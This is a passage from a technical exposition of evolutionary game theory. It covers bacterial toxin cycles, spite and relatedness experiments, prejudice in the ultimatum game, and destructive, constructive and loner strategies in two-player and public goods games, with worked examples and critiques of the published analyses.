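Bacterial toxins fit the last row of the table of greenbeards. In *E. coli*, one plasmid (a small ring of DNA) carries the genes for making the toxin colicin, for immunity to it and for bursting the cell to release the toxin. Only a few producers burst at any time. The falsebeard here is a resistant cell, which survives the toxin without making any. Resistance can lower fitness, because the mutations often damage proteins that the cell uses to take in nutrients.

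This can produce a cycle. Producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow producers. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2012), in *Evolution and Stability of Altruist Strategies in Microbial Games*, model it with these payoffs:

| | meets sensitive | meets resistant | meets producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Resistant** | 1 − ω | 1 − ω | 1 − ω |
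| **Producer** | 1 − 2ω + ε | 1 − 2ω | 1 − 2ω |

Resistance and toxin production each reduce a cell's fitness by ω, and producers gain ε from the resources that a killed cell leaves behind. The game is cyclic if ω is below 1/2 and ε is above 2ω. At the interior equilibrium, the population share of sensitive cells is ω/ε, that of producers is ω, and the rest are resistant.

By the earlier test for cyclic games, this equilibrium is stable if the product of the gains, ω²(ε − 2ω), exceeds the product of the losses, ω²(1 − 2ω). That requires ε > 1, so producers must gain more from a sensitive cell's death than the cell loses. If ε is below 2ω, producers can displace sensitive cells only above a threshold, as in Chao and Levin's broth. Resistant cells then displace the producers, sensitive cells displace the resistant ones, and the cycle ends with only sensitive cells.

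Even a stable equilibrium may not preserve all three types. With ω = 0.125 and ε = 1.25, the equilibrium has 10 per cent sensitive cells, 12.5 per cent producers and 77.5 per cent resistant cells. In simulations with 16,384 individuals, the proportions swung so widely before reaching these values that types died out. All three types survived with ω = 0.375 and ε = 1.75, where the swings were smaller.

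Adami and colleagues also let each individual choose among the three behaviours at random, with probabilities that could evolve. The average probabilities settled near the equilibrium shares even when ε was below 1. They caution that toxin release may be random in real cells even if resistance is not.

### Flasks and plates

In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale tested whether the cycle could maintain three strains of *E. coli*. In liquid, the resistant strain grew 0.59 times as fast as the sensitive strain and 1.91 times as fast as the producers. They kept the strains together for a week, or about 66 generations, moving a sample to fresh food every day, and ran each treatment three times.

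| Treatment | Daily transfer | Strains left after a week |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaken flask** | A drop of the mixed liquid | Resistant only |
| **Undisturbed plate** | A print on velvet that kept every patch in place | All three |
| **Mixed plate** | Several prints at different angles, which scrambled the patches | Resistant only |

The strains that disappeared had fallen below the level the biologists could detect. The mixed plates show that mixing, not growth in liquid, caused the loss. On the undisturbed plates, producers advanced into sensitive patches while resistant cells advanced into producer patches. The photographs could not show sensitive cells advancing into resistant patches, because the two strains looked alike, but the sensitive strain maintained its numbers. The biologists stopped after a week because sensitive cells had begun to evolve resistance, so the experiment does not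 show how long the three strains could have coexisted.

The same may happen outside the laboratory. According to The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*, Kirkup and Riley found signs of a similar cycle among *E. coli* in the intestines of mice, but other researchers were not convinced.

### Toxins and relatedness

Relatives who live together can help each other, but toxin producers need non-relatives nearby. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, tested this with toxin-producing and sensitive strains of another bacterium. Each population consisted of six tubes. In the high-relatedness treatment, half of the tubes started with only the producer strain and half with only the sensitive strain. In the intermediate-relatedness treatment, every tube started with an equal mix of both.

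They also varied whether competition was global or local. For global competition, they pooled all six tubes before picking the bacteria for the next round, so tubes with more growth contributed more bacteria. For local competition, every tube contributed equally. They repeated this for five transfers, with six populations in each of the four combinations.

| | Local competition | Global competition |
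|---|---|---|
| **One strain per tube** | Producers stayed near 50 per cent | Sensitive strain took over in all six populations |
| **Two strains per tube** | Producers increased | Producers increased |

Relatedness had a much larger effect than the scale of competition (F = 43.16 against F = 6.08, where a larger F means a clearer difference relative to random variation). When producers were kept apart from the cells their toxin could kill, making it slowed their growth and killed nothing. Under local competition the slower growth did not matter, because it did not reduce a tube's contribution. An earlier experiment with nearly the same design found the opposite pattern for a helpful trait, the production of iron-collecting molecules, which did best with high relatedness and global competition.

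In separate trials, producers increased relative to the sensitive strain from a starting share of 1 per cent upwards and did best at 50 per cent. A strain that differed from the producers only in lacking the toxin gene had no such advantage, so most of the producers' advantage comes from the toxin. In Inglis and colleagues' model, with two strains per tube and global competition, producers increase when x > c/h, the same condition as for immune harmers in a well-mixed population. A threshold below 1 per cent would mean that the toxin's harm to its victims, h, is over 100 times its cost to producers, c. But the main experiment started with 50 per cent producers, so it does not test how they fare when rare.

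### Prejudice in the ultimatum game

In Patra and colleagues' model of the ultimatum game, the mark of a player's type is prejudice. They call the four basic strategies unfair (UA), spiteful (UR), altruistic (FA) and fair (FR). Offers and demands in these strategies are either high (h) or low (l). Prejudiced players never adjust an offer or demand above h or below l.

Prejudice already works as marked harm when everyone is unfair. A prejudiced unfair player demands l + e from outsiders and so rejects their offer of l. The responder then loses l and the proposer loses 1 − l. With these values, the threshold for marked harm is x/(1 − x) > l/(1 − l), which simplifies to x > l. If l = 0.1, prejudiced players displace unprejudiced ones once they exceed 10 per cent of the population, however small e is.

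The size of e, the adjustment, matters for spiteful players, because two prejudiced ones make deals with each other only once e reaches a threshold. This was 0.2 in the earlier example, and in general it is

e_c = (h − l)/2.

Only the gap between the two offers matters. Patra and colleagues tested the stability of all eight corners under the replicator equation:

| Everyone is | e below e_c | e above e_c |
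|---|---|---|
| **Prejudiced and unfair** | ESS | neutrally stable |
| **Prejudiced and spiteful** | unstable | neutrally stable |
| **Prejudiced and fair** | neutrally stable | unstable |
| **Prejudiced and altruistic** | unstable | unstable |
| **Unprejudiced and unfair** | ESS | ESS |
| **Unprejudiced and fair** | neutrally stable | neutrally stable |
| **Unprejudiced and altruistic** | unstable | unstable |
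| **Unprejudiced and spiteful** | unstable | unstable |

When spite jumped to about half of the population in the simulations, nearly all the other players were unfair. The jump became sharper in larger populations, and Patra and colleagues compare it to a discontinuous phase transition in physics. The jump also appeared when each mutation spread or disappeared before the next arose.

The rules of the model suggest that the jump in spiteful strategies does not reflect a jump in spiteful acts. Above the threshold, prejudiced spiteful and prejudiced unfair players behave identically. Both offer l + e to each other and l to outsiders, accept every offer from prejudiced players, and reject low offers from outsiders. They differ only in a stated demand that no longer affects any deal. Their payoffs are therefore equal, and chance would produce an even split between them.

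This also bears on the runs that Patra and colleagues excluded from their infinite-population analysis. They counted only runs that ended at a corner, which were 75 per cent of runs below the threshold and 42 per cent above it, because a finite population with very rare mutation spends almost all its time with a single strategy. Above the threshold, then, they excluded most runs, and if spite accounts for about half of those they counted, only about a fifth of all starting populations there ended up entirely spiteful.

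Most of the excluded runs probably ended in mixtures of the two equivalent types. The replicator equation keeps the ratio between types with equal payoffs constant, so a population that starts with both can never become entirely spiteful. Patra and colleagues started their runs from a grid with steps of 0.05, on which 54 per cent of populations contain both types. Including the mixtures would still leave many players classed as spiteful, but all-spiteful populations would no longer seem a typical outcome.

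## Destructive and constructive agents in two-player games

Destructive agents leave the game and damage whoever still plays it. Like the marked harmers of the previous section, they harm outsiders and spare each other, but they don't need to recognise anyone to do so. *Stability of pairwise social dilemma games* (Khatun, Shen and colleagues, 2024) adds them to games between cooperators and defectors. It also studies constructive agents, who leave the game and benefit whoever still plays it.

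### Four games from two numbers

Two cooperators who meet earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1 + D_g and the cooperator earns −D_r. D_g is therefore the gain from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it, and D_r is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Their signs determine the game:

| Game | D_g | D_r | Outcome with cooperators and defectors only |
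|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | positive | positive | All defectors |
| **Stag hunt** | negative | positive | All cooperators or all defectors |
| **Chicken** | positive | negative | A stable mixture |
| **Harmony** | negative | negative | All cooperators |

Two earlier examples fit this scheme. If the payoffs of the additive game are divided by 2, altruists and passive types play a prisoner's dilemma with D_g = D_r = 0.5. The snowdrift game is a chicken game with D_g = 0.7 and D_r = −0.3. People also seem to respond to these two numbers. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* cites an experiment in which volunteers correctly perceived how strong a dilemma was and acted accordingly.

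A destructive agent earns a fixed payoff d in every encounter, and a player who meets one loses d₁:

| | meets a cooperator | meets a defector | meets a destructive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 1 | −D_r | −d₁ |
| **Defector** | 1 + D_g | 0 | −d₁ |
| **Destructive agent** | d | d | d |

Khatun and colleagues keep d and d₁ below 1, so leaving the game always pays less than mutual cooperation.

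### When destructive agents take over

In a population of destructive agents, residents earn d, while a rare cooperator or defector earns −d₁. A fully destructive population is therefore stable in all four games if d + d₁ is positive. In a population of defectors, residents earn 0 and a rare destructive agent earns d, so destructive agents can invade if d is positive. Cooperators earn 1 from each other, so destructive agents cannot invade them if d is below 1. Defectors cannot invade them either if D_g is negative, which holds in the harmony and stag-hunt games.

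When d is between 0 and 1, the only stable outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is a population of only destructive agents. Cooperators earn less than defectors in every mixture and die out, and destructive agents then displace the defectors. Each remaining agent earns d, which is more than defectors earned from each other. Destructive agents harm only players, so the damage stops when no players remain.

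In the harmony and stag-hunt games, cooperation remains stable but gains a rival. If the population contains only cooperators and destructive agents, cooperators take over if their share is above

(d + d₁) / (1 + d₁)

and disappear if it is below. With d = 0.2 and d₁ = 0.4, this threshold is 43 per cent.

Khatun and colleagues report a different result for defectors when destructive agents receive nothing for leaving (d = 0). A rare destructive agent then earns the same as the defectors around it, so the corner test is inconclusive. They analyze this case further and conclude that defection is stable, which would give the prisoner's dilemma two stable outcomes and the stag hunt three, but they misread a sign in that analysis. The variable they track near the corner equals minus the share of destructive agents, so destructive agents are spreading when it falls.

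Comparing payoffs directly leads to the same correction. If destructive agents make up a share z of a population of defectors, a defector earns −d₁z and a destructive agent earns 0. Destructive agents therefore earn more at any starting share, but the difference is tiny while they are rare. With d₁ = 0.4, they need about 256 units of time to grow from 1 per cent to half of the population. If they also receive a payoff of d = 0.1, they need about 32. A simulation that stopped early could easily suggest that destructive agents with d = 0 do not displace defectors.

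### The mixture in the chicken game

Without destructive agents, the chicken game settles at a cooperator share of −D_r/(D_g − D_r), where everyone earns

v = −D_r(1 + D_g) / (D_g − D_r).

By the entry test for edges, this mixture is stable against destructive agents if v exceeds d. If v is below d, destructive agents can invade, and the only stable outcome is a population of destructive agents alone.

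When D_g = 0.5, D_r = −0.5, d = 0.2 and d₁ = 0.4, the mixture is half cooperators and half defectors, and v is 0.75. A destructive agent would earn only 0.2, so the mixture is stable. In the snowdrift game v is 0.51, so a smaller payoff for leaving is enough to make the mixture unstable.

Since the all-destructive corner is stable too, something must separate the two basins of attraction. Cooperators and defectors earn the same only when their numbers are in the ratio they have in the mixture. At that ratio, each earns v from other players and loses d₁ to each destructive agent it meets, so all three types earn the same when the share of destructive agents is

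z = (v − d) / (v + d₁).

With these numbers, z is 0.55/1.15, or about 48 per cent, and cooperators and defectors each make up about 26 per cent. All three weights from the interior test are negative (−0.3, −0.3 and −0.55), so this equilibrium is a saddle. Khatun and colleagues omit it from the list of equilibria in their appendix, although they mention a saddle when they describe the chicken game.

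The damage d₁ appears in the position of the saddle but not in the condition v > d. Nobody in the mixture has met a destructive agent, so the damage one could do has no effect on whether the first few spread. Near the mixture, a small group of destructive agents shrinks at a rate of 0.55, and a disturbance in the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks at a rate of 0.25, whatever the value of d₁. More damage only makes it easier for a large group to take over. The following thresholds all use d = 0.2:

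| Damage d₁ | Share needed to displace cooperators and defectors in equal numbers (chicken) | Share needed to displace cooperators alone (harmony or stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 42% |

The first row shows that the second stable outcome does not depend on damage. *Evolution of cooperation in a three-strategy game* (2024) describes the same two outcomes for a snowdrift game with loners, who leave the game without harming anyone. The second outcome exists alongside the mixture because leaving gives a higher payoff than playing when too few others play.

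In the stag hunt, the mixture of cooperators and defectors is a threshold that populations move away from. With D_g = −0.5 and D_r = 0.5, its average payoff is 0.25, so for d = 0.2 there is again an interior equilibrium, at about 46 per cent cooperators, 46 per cent defectors and 8 per cent destructive agents. This equilibrium is unstable in every direction, and populations that leave it end up as all cooperators or all destructive agents. Those that first move towards all defectors also end up as all destructive agents.

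### Why cooperators gain nothing

In none of these games do destructive agents help cooperators. If x is the share of cooperators and y the share of defectors, a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's is

−D_g x − D_r y.

Destructive agents take the same amount from cooperators and defectors, so the damage cancels out when their payoffs are compared. Destructive agents can slow the competition between the two by reducing the number of encounters between players, but they cannot reverse it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls in every population, with or without destructive agents.

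Destructive agents can sustain cooperation through a cycle in some public goods games, but only if cooperators can invade a population of destructive agents. Cooperators never can in the two-player matrix, because a cooperator who meets a destructive agent earns −d₁. Khatun and colleagues contrast two-player games with games in larger groups, but the games also differ in whether a cooperator gets a return on its own contribution. In *The Joker effect* (Arenas, Camacho and colleagues, 2011), it does, even when everyone else in the group is destructive. That return can exceed the cost and the damage even in a group of two.

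Khatun and colleagues point out that their setting makes cooperation difficult because players meet once, anonymously and at random. They suggest adding repeated encounters or a network. Either could let cooperators and defectors meet destructive agents at different rates, in which case the damage would no longer cancel out when their payoffs are compared.

### Agents who leave and help

Constructive agents also earn d in every encounter, but a player who meets one gains d₂. The analysis is the same as before with −d₁ replaced by d₂, so a population of constructive agents is stable if d exceeds d₂.

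When d is larger than d₂, constructive agents change which outcomes are stable in the same way destructive agents do. They displace defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, and all-constructive becomes a second stable outcome alongside cooperation in the harmony and stag-hunt games. With d = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.1, they also displace cooperators who start as less than a third of the population, if there are no defectors. A type that benefits everyone it meets can therefore end cooperation, as long as it keeps more than it gives, although the benefit makes this harder than it would be for a destructive agent with the same payoff.

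If d₂ exceeds d, players earn more from constructive agents than constructive agents earn themselves, and both cooperators and defectors can invade. In the prisoner's dilemma this produces a stable mixture of defectors and constructive agents. A defector earns nothing from other defectors and d₂ from each constructive agent, so the two types earn the same when constructive agents have a share of

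d / d₂.

With d = 0.1 and d₂ = 0.4, the mixture contains 25 per cent constructive agents and 75 per cent defectors. Constructive agents earn more than defectors and spread when their share is below 25 per cent, and the reverse holds above it. If D_r is 0.5, a rare cooperator would on average gain 0.1 from the constructive agents but lose 0.375 to the defectors, so cooperators could not spread. Every population that starts with all three types ends at this mixture.

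Larger gifts support more defectors without making anyone in the mixture better off. If d₂ doubles to 0.8, the share of constructive agents halves to 12.5 per cent, and everyone still earns 0.1.

The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, one with only cooperators and the other with the same mixture of defectors and constructive agents. In the harmony game, constructive agents who give more than they keep have no lasting effect, and cooperators take over.

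In the chicken game, the outcome depends again on v, the payoff in the mixture of cooperators and defectors. If v exceeds d, constructive agents cannot enter. If v is below d and d is below d₂, all three types coexist stably, with constructive agents at a share of

(d − v) / (d₂ − v).

In the snowdrift game with d = 0.6 and d₂ = 0.8, this gives 31 per cent constructive agents, 21 per cent cooperators and 48 per cent defectors. The share of cooperators falls from 30 to 21 per cent and everyone's payoff rises from 0.51 to 0.6, although Khatun and colleagues call the effect of such agents on the chicken game negligible.

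### Both kinds of agent at once

Khatun and colleagues then put all four types in one population. They report between one and four stable states for d between 0 and 1, depending on the game and on whether constructive agents give more than they keep:

| Game | If d is at least d₂ | If d is below d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | One: a mixture of both agents | Three: defectors with both agents; a mixture of both agents; destructive agents alone |
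| **Stag hunt** | Two: cooperators; a mixture of both agents | Four: cooperators, and the three states of the prisoner's dilemma |
| **Harmony** | Two: cooperators; a mixture of both agents | The same two |
| **Chicken, v above d** | Two: cooperators with defectors; a mixture of both agents | The same two |
| **Chicken, v below d** | One: a mixture of both agents | The same one |

These results become much simpler once one notices that both kinds of agent always earn d. Selection therefore never changes their ratio. Let a be the destructive share of all agents, which stays at its starting value. A player who meets a random agent then gains, on average,

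e = (1 − a)d₂ − a d₁,

and the population behaves like one with a single kind of agent that has this effect on players. If e is below d, the agents together act like destructive ones, and a population of agents keeps players out. If e is above d, they act like generous constructive ones, and players can invade. The dividing line is

a = (d₂ − d) / (d₁ + d₂).

Khatun and colleagues use d = 0.1 and d₁ = d₂ = 0.4 for their example with three and four stable states, which gives a threshold of 37.5 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, if more than 37.5 per cent of the agents are destructive at the start, the final population consists only of agents. If 20 per cent are destructive at the start, e is 0.24 and the final population is about 58 per cent defectors, 33 per cent constructive agents and 8 per cent destructive agents.

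The three states in the prisoner's dilemma are therefore parts of one continuous line of rest points. The line starts at a population of only destructive agents, runs through mixtures of destructive and constructive agents, and turns off at 37.5 per cent towards the mixture of defectors and constructive agents. None of these rest points is asymptotically stable in the sense used so far, because nothing restores the ratio of destructive to constructive agents after a small disturbance, so the population stays at a neighbouring point on the line. The four outcomes counted in the stag hunt are a population of only cooperators, which is asymptotically stable, and three stretches of this line.

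A state with all four types can also withstand small disturbances, although Khatun and colleagues describe it as unstable for all parameter values. It requires a chicken game with v < d < e. In the snowdrift game with d = 0.6, d₂ = 0.8 and d₁ = 0.4, suppose one agent in ten is destructive, so that e is 0.68. The population then settles at about 14 per cent cooperators, 33 per cent defectors, 48 per cent constructive agents and 5 per cent destructive agents. This state does not exist in Khatun and colleagues' own example of a chicken game, which has v = 0.75 and d = 0.1.

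The line of rest points exists only under the assumption that neither damaging nor helping others lowers an agent's own payoff. If constructive agents earned slightly less than destructive ones, perhaps because helping takes effort, they would always do worse and would disappear. The prisoner's dilemma would then again have one stable outcome, all destructive agents. If destructive agents earned slightly less, they would disappear instead, leaving defectors with constructive agents whenever d₂ exceeds the constructive agents' payoff. The three and four stable states therefore depend on the tie, and two such different behaviours seem unlikely to have exactly the same payoff in nature.

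### Is a paid destructive agent spiteful?

A player who meets a destructive agent loses d₁. The agent is spiteful only if it loses too, and whether it does depends on what else it could have done.

A destructive agent could instead leave without harming anyone, as a loner does, and still earn d. The damage therefore has no effect on the agent's own payoff, which makes it weak spite in Foster and colleagues' terms, whether d is positive or zero. The damage would be selfish if the agent received d because of it, as a looter does, but Khatun and colleagues describe d as an incentive to leave.

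The other alternative is to stay and play. In the chicken-game example, a lone destructive agent among cooperators and defectors earns 0.2 while everyone else earns 0.75. It gives up 0.55 and harms those it meets, which looks like spite, and selection removes it. Among defectors, it earns more than they do, so selection favours it. By this comparison, destructive agents spread exactly where they sacrifice no payoff.

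Destructive agents are better compared with loners, who leave the game without doing damage, because this separates the effect of the damage from the effect of leaving. Loners are also a competitor missing from the game. If doing damage lowered an agent's own payoff even slightly, loners would earn more than destructive agents in every population and displace them, just as passive types displace spiteful ones in the additive game. The success of destructive agents that receive a payoff is therefore mostly evidence that leaving is advantageous.

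Khatun and colleagues compare their agents to psychological types: loners are individualistic, destructive agents competitive and constructive agents prosocial. They propose several further types for future work, including one they call sadomasochistic, which accepts a negative payoff for leaving and harms others. This type is spiteful in the strict sense, and the same tests apply to it. Suppose it loses k in every encounter, so that d = −k. Defectors now resist it when it is rare, because they earn 0 from each other. But a population of such agents resists both cooperators and defectors if d₁ exceeds k, and among defectors the agents spread once their share exceeds

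k / d₁.

With k = 0.1 and d₁ = 0.4, the threshold is 25 per cent. The same condition applies to greenbeards that harm everyone but are immune themselves. Another proposed type, the martyr, accepts a loss to help others. It cannot invade defectors either, and a population of martyrs can itself be invaded, because any other type of player who joins receives their help without sharing their loss.

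## Destructive agents in public goods games

In a public goods game, players can contribute to a common project whose proceeds the whole group shares, so contributors get back part of what they put in. The two-player games of the previous section had no such return, and destructive agents never helped cooperators in them. Arenas and colleagues show that in public goods games, destructive agents, which they call jokers, can repeatedly restore cooperation.

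### Six invasion tests

Groups of n players form at random from a population of M. Each cooperator pays 1, which the project multiplies by r. Each destructive agent stays out of the project, earns nothing and does damage d to it. (In the previous section, d was the agent's own payoff, which is zero here.) The cooperators and defectors in the group share the proceeds and the damage equally. With m cooperators and j destructive agents in the group, a defector earns

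(rm − dj) / (n − j)

and a cooperator earns 1 less.

A rare newcomer spreads if it earns more than the residents. With three strategies, there are six comparisons to make. The newcomer always plays with n − 1 residents, but a resident is grouped with the newcomer only with probability (n − 1)/(M − 1). For example, a lone destructive agent among cooperators earns 0. A cooperator earns r − 1 in a group without the destructive agent and r − 1 − d/(n − 1) in a group with it, so its average payoff is r − 1 − d/(M − 1). The last two columns below use n = 5, r = 3, d = 0.4 and M = 100.

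| Newcomer | Residents | Newcomer spreads if | Newcomer earns | Residents earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defector** | Cooperators | r < n(M − 1)/(M − n) | 2.40 | 1.98 |
| **Cooperator** | Defectors | r > n(M − 1)/(M − n) | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| **Destructive agent** | Defectors | always | 0 | −0.004 |
| **Defector** | Destructive agents | never | −1.60 | 0 |
| **Cooperator** | Destructive agents | r > 1 + (n − 1)d | 0.40 | 0 |
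| **Destructive agent** | Cooperators | r < 1 + d/(M − 1) | 0 | 2.00 |

In a large population, the first condition becomes r < n. Contributing then costs more than it returns to the contributor when everyone takes part, which is the usual dilemma. Within the dilemma, there are three possible outcomes:

- If r is above 1 + (n − 1)d, defectors replace cooperators, destructive agents replace defectors, and cooperators replace destructive agents.
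- If r is between 1 + d/(M − 1) and 1 + (n − 1)d, cooperators and destructive agents each resist the other. Defectors still invade cooperators and then give way to destructive agents, so only destructive agents remain.
- If r is below 1 + d/(M − 1), destructive agents invade both other types directly. This region disappears as the population grows.

A large population therefore cycles if n > r > 1 + (n − 1)d, which is possible only when d is below 1. With n = 5 and r = 3, d must be below 0.5. The lower bound on r comes from the case where a cooperator's group contains only destructive agents besides itself. As the only participant, the cooperator receives all of r but also bears all the damage from the other n − 1 agents.

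### How cooperators overtake defectors

Defectors earn more than cooperators in every group, yet cooperators can earn more on average across groups. In a group with S participants, a contributor gets back r/S of the 1 it pays, so contributing is profitable if S is below r. Destructive agents take up places in the group without participating, which makes S smaller. If z is their share of a large population, a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's is

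(r/n)(1 + z + z² + … + zⁿ⁻¹) − 1.

With n = 5 and r = 3, cooperators earn 0.33 less than defectors when z is 10 per cent and 1.46 more when it is 90 per cent. The two types earn the same when z is about 41 per cent.

The damage does not appear in this formula because cooperators and defectors bear it equally. It matters earlier in the cycle, when it pushes the defectors' payoff below zero and lets destructive agents displace them. If the damage is zero, defectors and non-participants both earn nothing once cooperators have gone, and every mix of the two is a rest point. Cooperators can invade mixes with more than 41 per cent non-participants, but defectors then exploit the cooperators. Arenas and colleagues find that the population ends up with a majority of defectors and no cooperators.

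They compare the effect to wartime alliances against a common enemy. But players in the model have no memory and do not react to threats. Cooperators spread only because they get back much of what they contribute when groups are small. By Hamilton's definitions, contributing is altruistic in a group with more than r participants, but in a smaller group it also benefits the contributor. If all the benefit of contributing went to others, destructive agents would not enable cooperators to spread.

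### A worked example with two players

Groups of two make the game an ordinary matrix game. With r = 1.8 and d = 0.4, the payoffs are

| | meets a cooperator | meets a defector | meets a destructive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Defector** | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **Destructive agent** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cooperator earns 0.4 when it meets a destructive agent, because its contribution returns 1.8 and it loses the cost of 1 and the damage of 0.4. This entry is important because Khatun and colleagues leave the return of 1.8 out of the matrix they use, so cooperators cannot invade destructive agents and there is no cycle.

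The earlier interior test gives weights of 0.04 for cooperators, 0.68 for defectors and 0.09 for destructive agents. Dividing by their sum, 0.81, gives an equilibrium with about 5 per cent cooperators, 84 per cent defectors and 11 per cent destructive agents. All three types earn zero there, as everyone does in a population of defectors.

At this equilibrium the trace is 0.0395 and the determinant is 0.0037, so by the earlier test the population spirals outward. A small disturbance grows more than eightfold with each turn, which takes about 109 units of time. The spiral is outward because of the product rule for cyclic games. A rare destructive agent among defectors earns the same as they do, so one of the three gains is zero and the product of the gains cannot exceed the product of the losses.

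Increasing the damage d raises the share of cooperators at the equilibrium but leaves the share of destructive agents, z, unchanged. This is because cooperators and defectors earn the same at only one value of z, which depends on n and r. When d rises, there must be more cooperators to exploit, or the defectors' payoff would fall below zero. With n = 5, r = 3 and d = 0.4, the equilibrium has about 8 per cent cooperators, 51 per cent defectors and 41 per cent destructive agents. It is again an unstable spiral.

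### The cycle without mutation

Without mutation, Arenas and colleagues find that the population approaches a heteroclinic cycle through the three corners. Its visits to the all-defector corner lengthen especially fast, because destructive agents have almost no advantage there while they are rare. Their share z grows at the rate dz², so with d = 0.4 they need about 250 units of time to take over, starting from a share of 1 per cent. In that time, with n = 5 and r = 3, the cooperators' share shrinks at a rate of 0.4 and falls by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

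A real population would have lost its cooperators long before then, so the cycle can repeatedly restore cooperation only if something reintroduces the types that have disappeared.

### How mutation changes the equilibria

Mutation alone keeps some cooperators in a public goods game. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025) analyse the game with only cooperators and defectors. Without mutation, the only equilibria are all defectors (stable) and all cooperators (unstable). If individuals switch type at a fixed rate μ, there is one stable mixture. Cooperators always make up less than half of it, and their share rises with μ. For n = 5 and r = 3, the formula gives 0.25 per cent cooperators at μ = 0.001, 2.4 per cent at 0.01 and 19 per cent at 0.1.

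The outcome also depends on how mutation works. Balabanova and colleagues consider copying errors, where a fraction q of each type's offspring belong to the other type. Payoffs act as birth rates in this version, and defectors earn nothing from each other, so an all-defector population produces no mutants. With n = 5 and r = 3, this population remains stable until q exceeds 1/7. Above that, a mixture is again stable, with 37.5 per cent cooperators at q = 1/4.

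For the game with destructive agents, Arenas and colleagues use the first kind of mutation. Each type switches to each of the others at rate μ:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ) + μ(1 − 3xᵢ).

With mutation, the corners are no longer rest points. When the mutation rate μ is small, the only equilibrium is the interior one, and it still repels nearby populations. Because paths cannot leave the triangle and have no equilibrium to settle at, they must approach a closed loop, called a limit cycle. The population therefore ends up with the same swings whatever its starting shares. The earlier result that three-strategy games have no limit cycles does not apply, because it assumes pairwise payoffs and no mutation.

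Mutation also limits how long each stage can last. While defectors dominate, the share of destructive agents grows at about dz² + μ, if one ignores the few remaining cooperators. The takeover then needs roughly

π / (2√(dμ))

units of time, however rare destructive agents were at the start. With d = 0.4, this is about 80 at μ = 0.001 and 250 at μ = 0.0001.

The swings become larger when destructive agents do more damage and smaller when mutation is more frequent. Arenas and colleagues find that for n = 5, r = 3 and d = 0.4, the swings disappear in a Hopf bifurcation at a mutation rate of around 0.01. Below that rate, cooperation comes in short bursts, and cooperators are rare for most of each cycle. Above it, the population settles at a stable mixture. A likely reason is that frequent mutation gives defectors a steady supply of cooperators to exploit, which offsets the damage and keeps destructive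 agents from taking over.

### Loners who take a fixed income

Non-participants can also produce a cycle without harming anyone. In *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004) let players stay out and earn a fixed income σ, which is positive but less than the r − 1 that cooperators earn among themselves. These loners displace defectors because defectors earn nothing from each other. When most of the population stays out, groups are small and cooperators again do better than defectors.

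If only one person wants to play, the game does not take place and that person also receives σ. A cooperator can therefore profit from its own contribution only in a group of at least two, which requires r > 2. If r is 2 or less, every population that starts with all three types ends up with only loners, apart from short bursts of cooperation after random shocks. This limit does not apply with destructive agents, because a cooperator can run the project alone, as in the example with r = 1.8.

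If r exceeds 2, the population circles an interior equilibrium on a closed orbit. Hauert and colleagues prove this by rewriting the equations to show that one quantity stays constant along each path. With n = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the equilibrium has about 27 per cent cooperators, 27 per cent defectors and 46 per cent loners. All three types earn an average of σ over a full orbit, so on average the public project leaves nobody better off than a loner. A higher σ increases the share of cooperators at the equilibrium without changing the share of loners, just as more damage does in the game with destructive agents.

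Topaz (2025), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, points out that a rare cooperator or defector among loners has a growth rate of exactly zero, because it almost never finds anyone to play with. Neither type therefore shrinks rapidly while loners dominate, but cooperators do shrink rapidly before destructive agents displace defectors.

| | Loners (r > 2) | Destructive agents |
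|---|---|---|
| **Non-participants earn** | σ | 0 |
| **Effect on participants** | none | damage d |
| **Without mutation** | closed orbits set by the starting shares | heteroclinic cycle |
| **With a little mutation** | stable mixture | limit cycle |

After any disturbance, a population on a closed orbit moves to another orbit and does not tend to return. Arenas and colleagues therefore regard the cycle with destructive agents as more robust. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (Requejo, Camacho and colleagues, 2012) reports that Mobilia had found the same pattern in rock-paper-scissors games. Mutation turned neutral orbits into a stable mixture, but produced a limit cycle if the interior equilibrium was already unstable.

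### Cycles in finite populations

Requejo and colleagues tested whether the cycle survives chance in populations of 100 and 1,000, again with n = 5, r = 3 and d = 0.4. They used three rules for how strategies spread:

- **Unconditional imitation:** a random individual copies another if the other earns more.
- **Proportional update:** it copies the other with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.
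- **Moran process:** individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness, and each offspring replaces another member of the population.

The cycle appeared under all three rules when mutation was rare. In the population of 100, one strategy almost always made up more than 95 per cent if the mutation rate was below about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, depending on the rule. The population then stayed near that state until a mutant of the next type in the cycle appeared. At higher rates, up to about 10⁻³ to 10⁻², it spent as much time in transition as it did near states with a single strategy. At still higher rates, defectors usually dominated.

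Under unconditional imitation with rare mutation, each type dominates a third of the time. The mutant that can invade the dominant type arrives equally often at each stage of the cycle and always takes over, so the amount of damage does not affect these shares as long as the cycle exists. Proportional update gives the same result in the limit of very rare mutation. At ordinary mutation rates it favours defectors, because the first destructive agent earns only 0.004 more than they do and takes a long time to spread.

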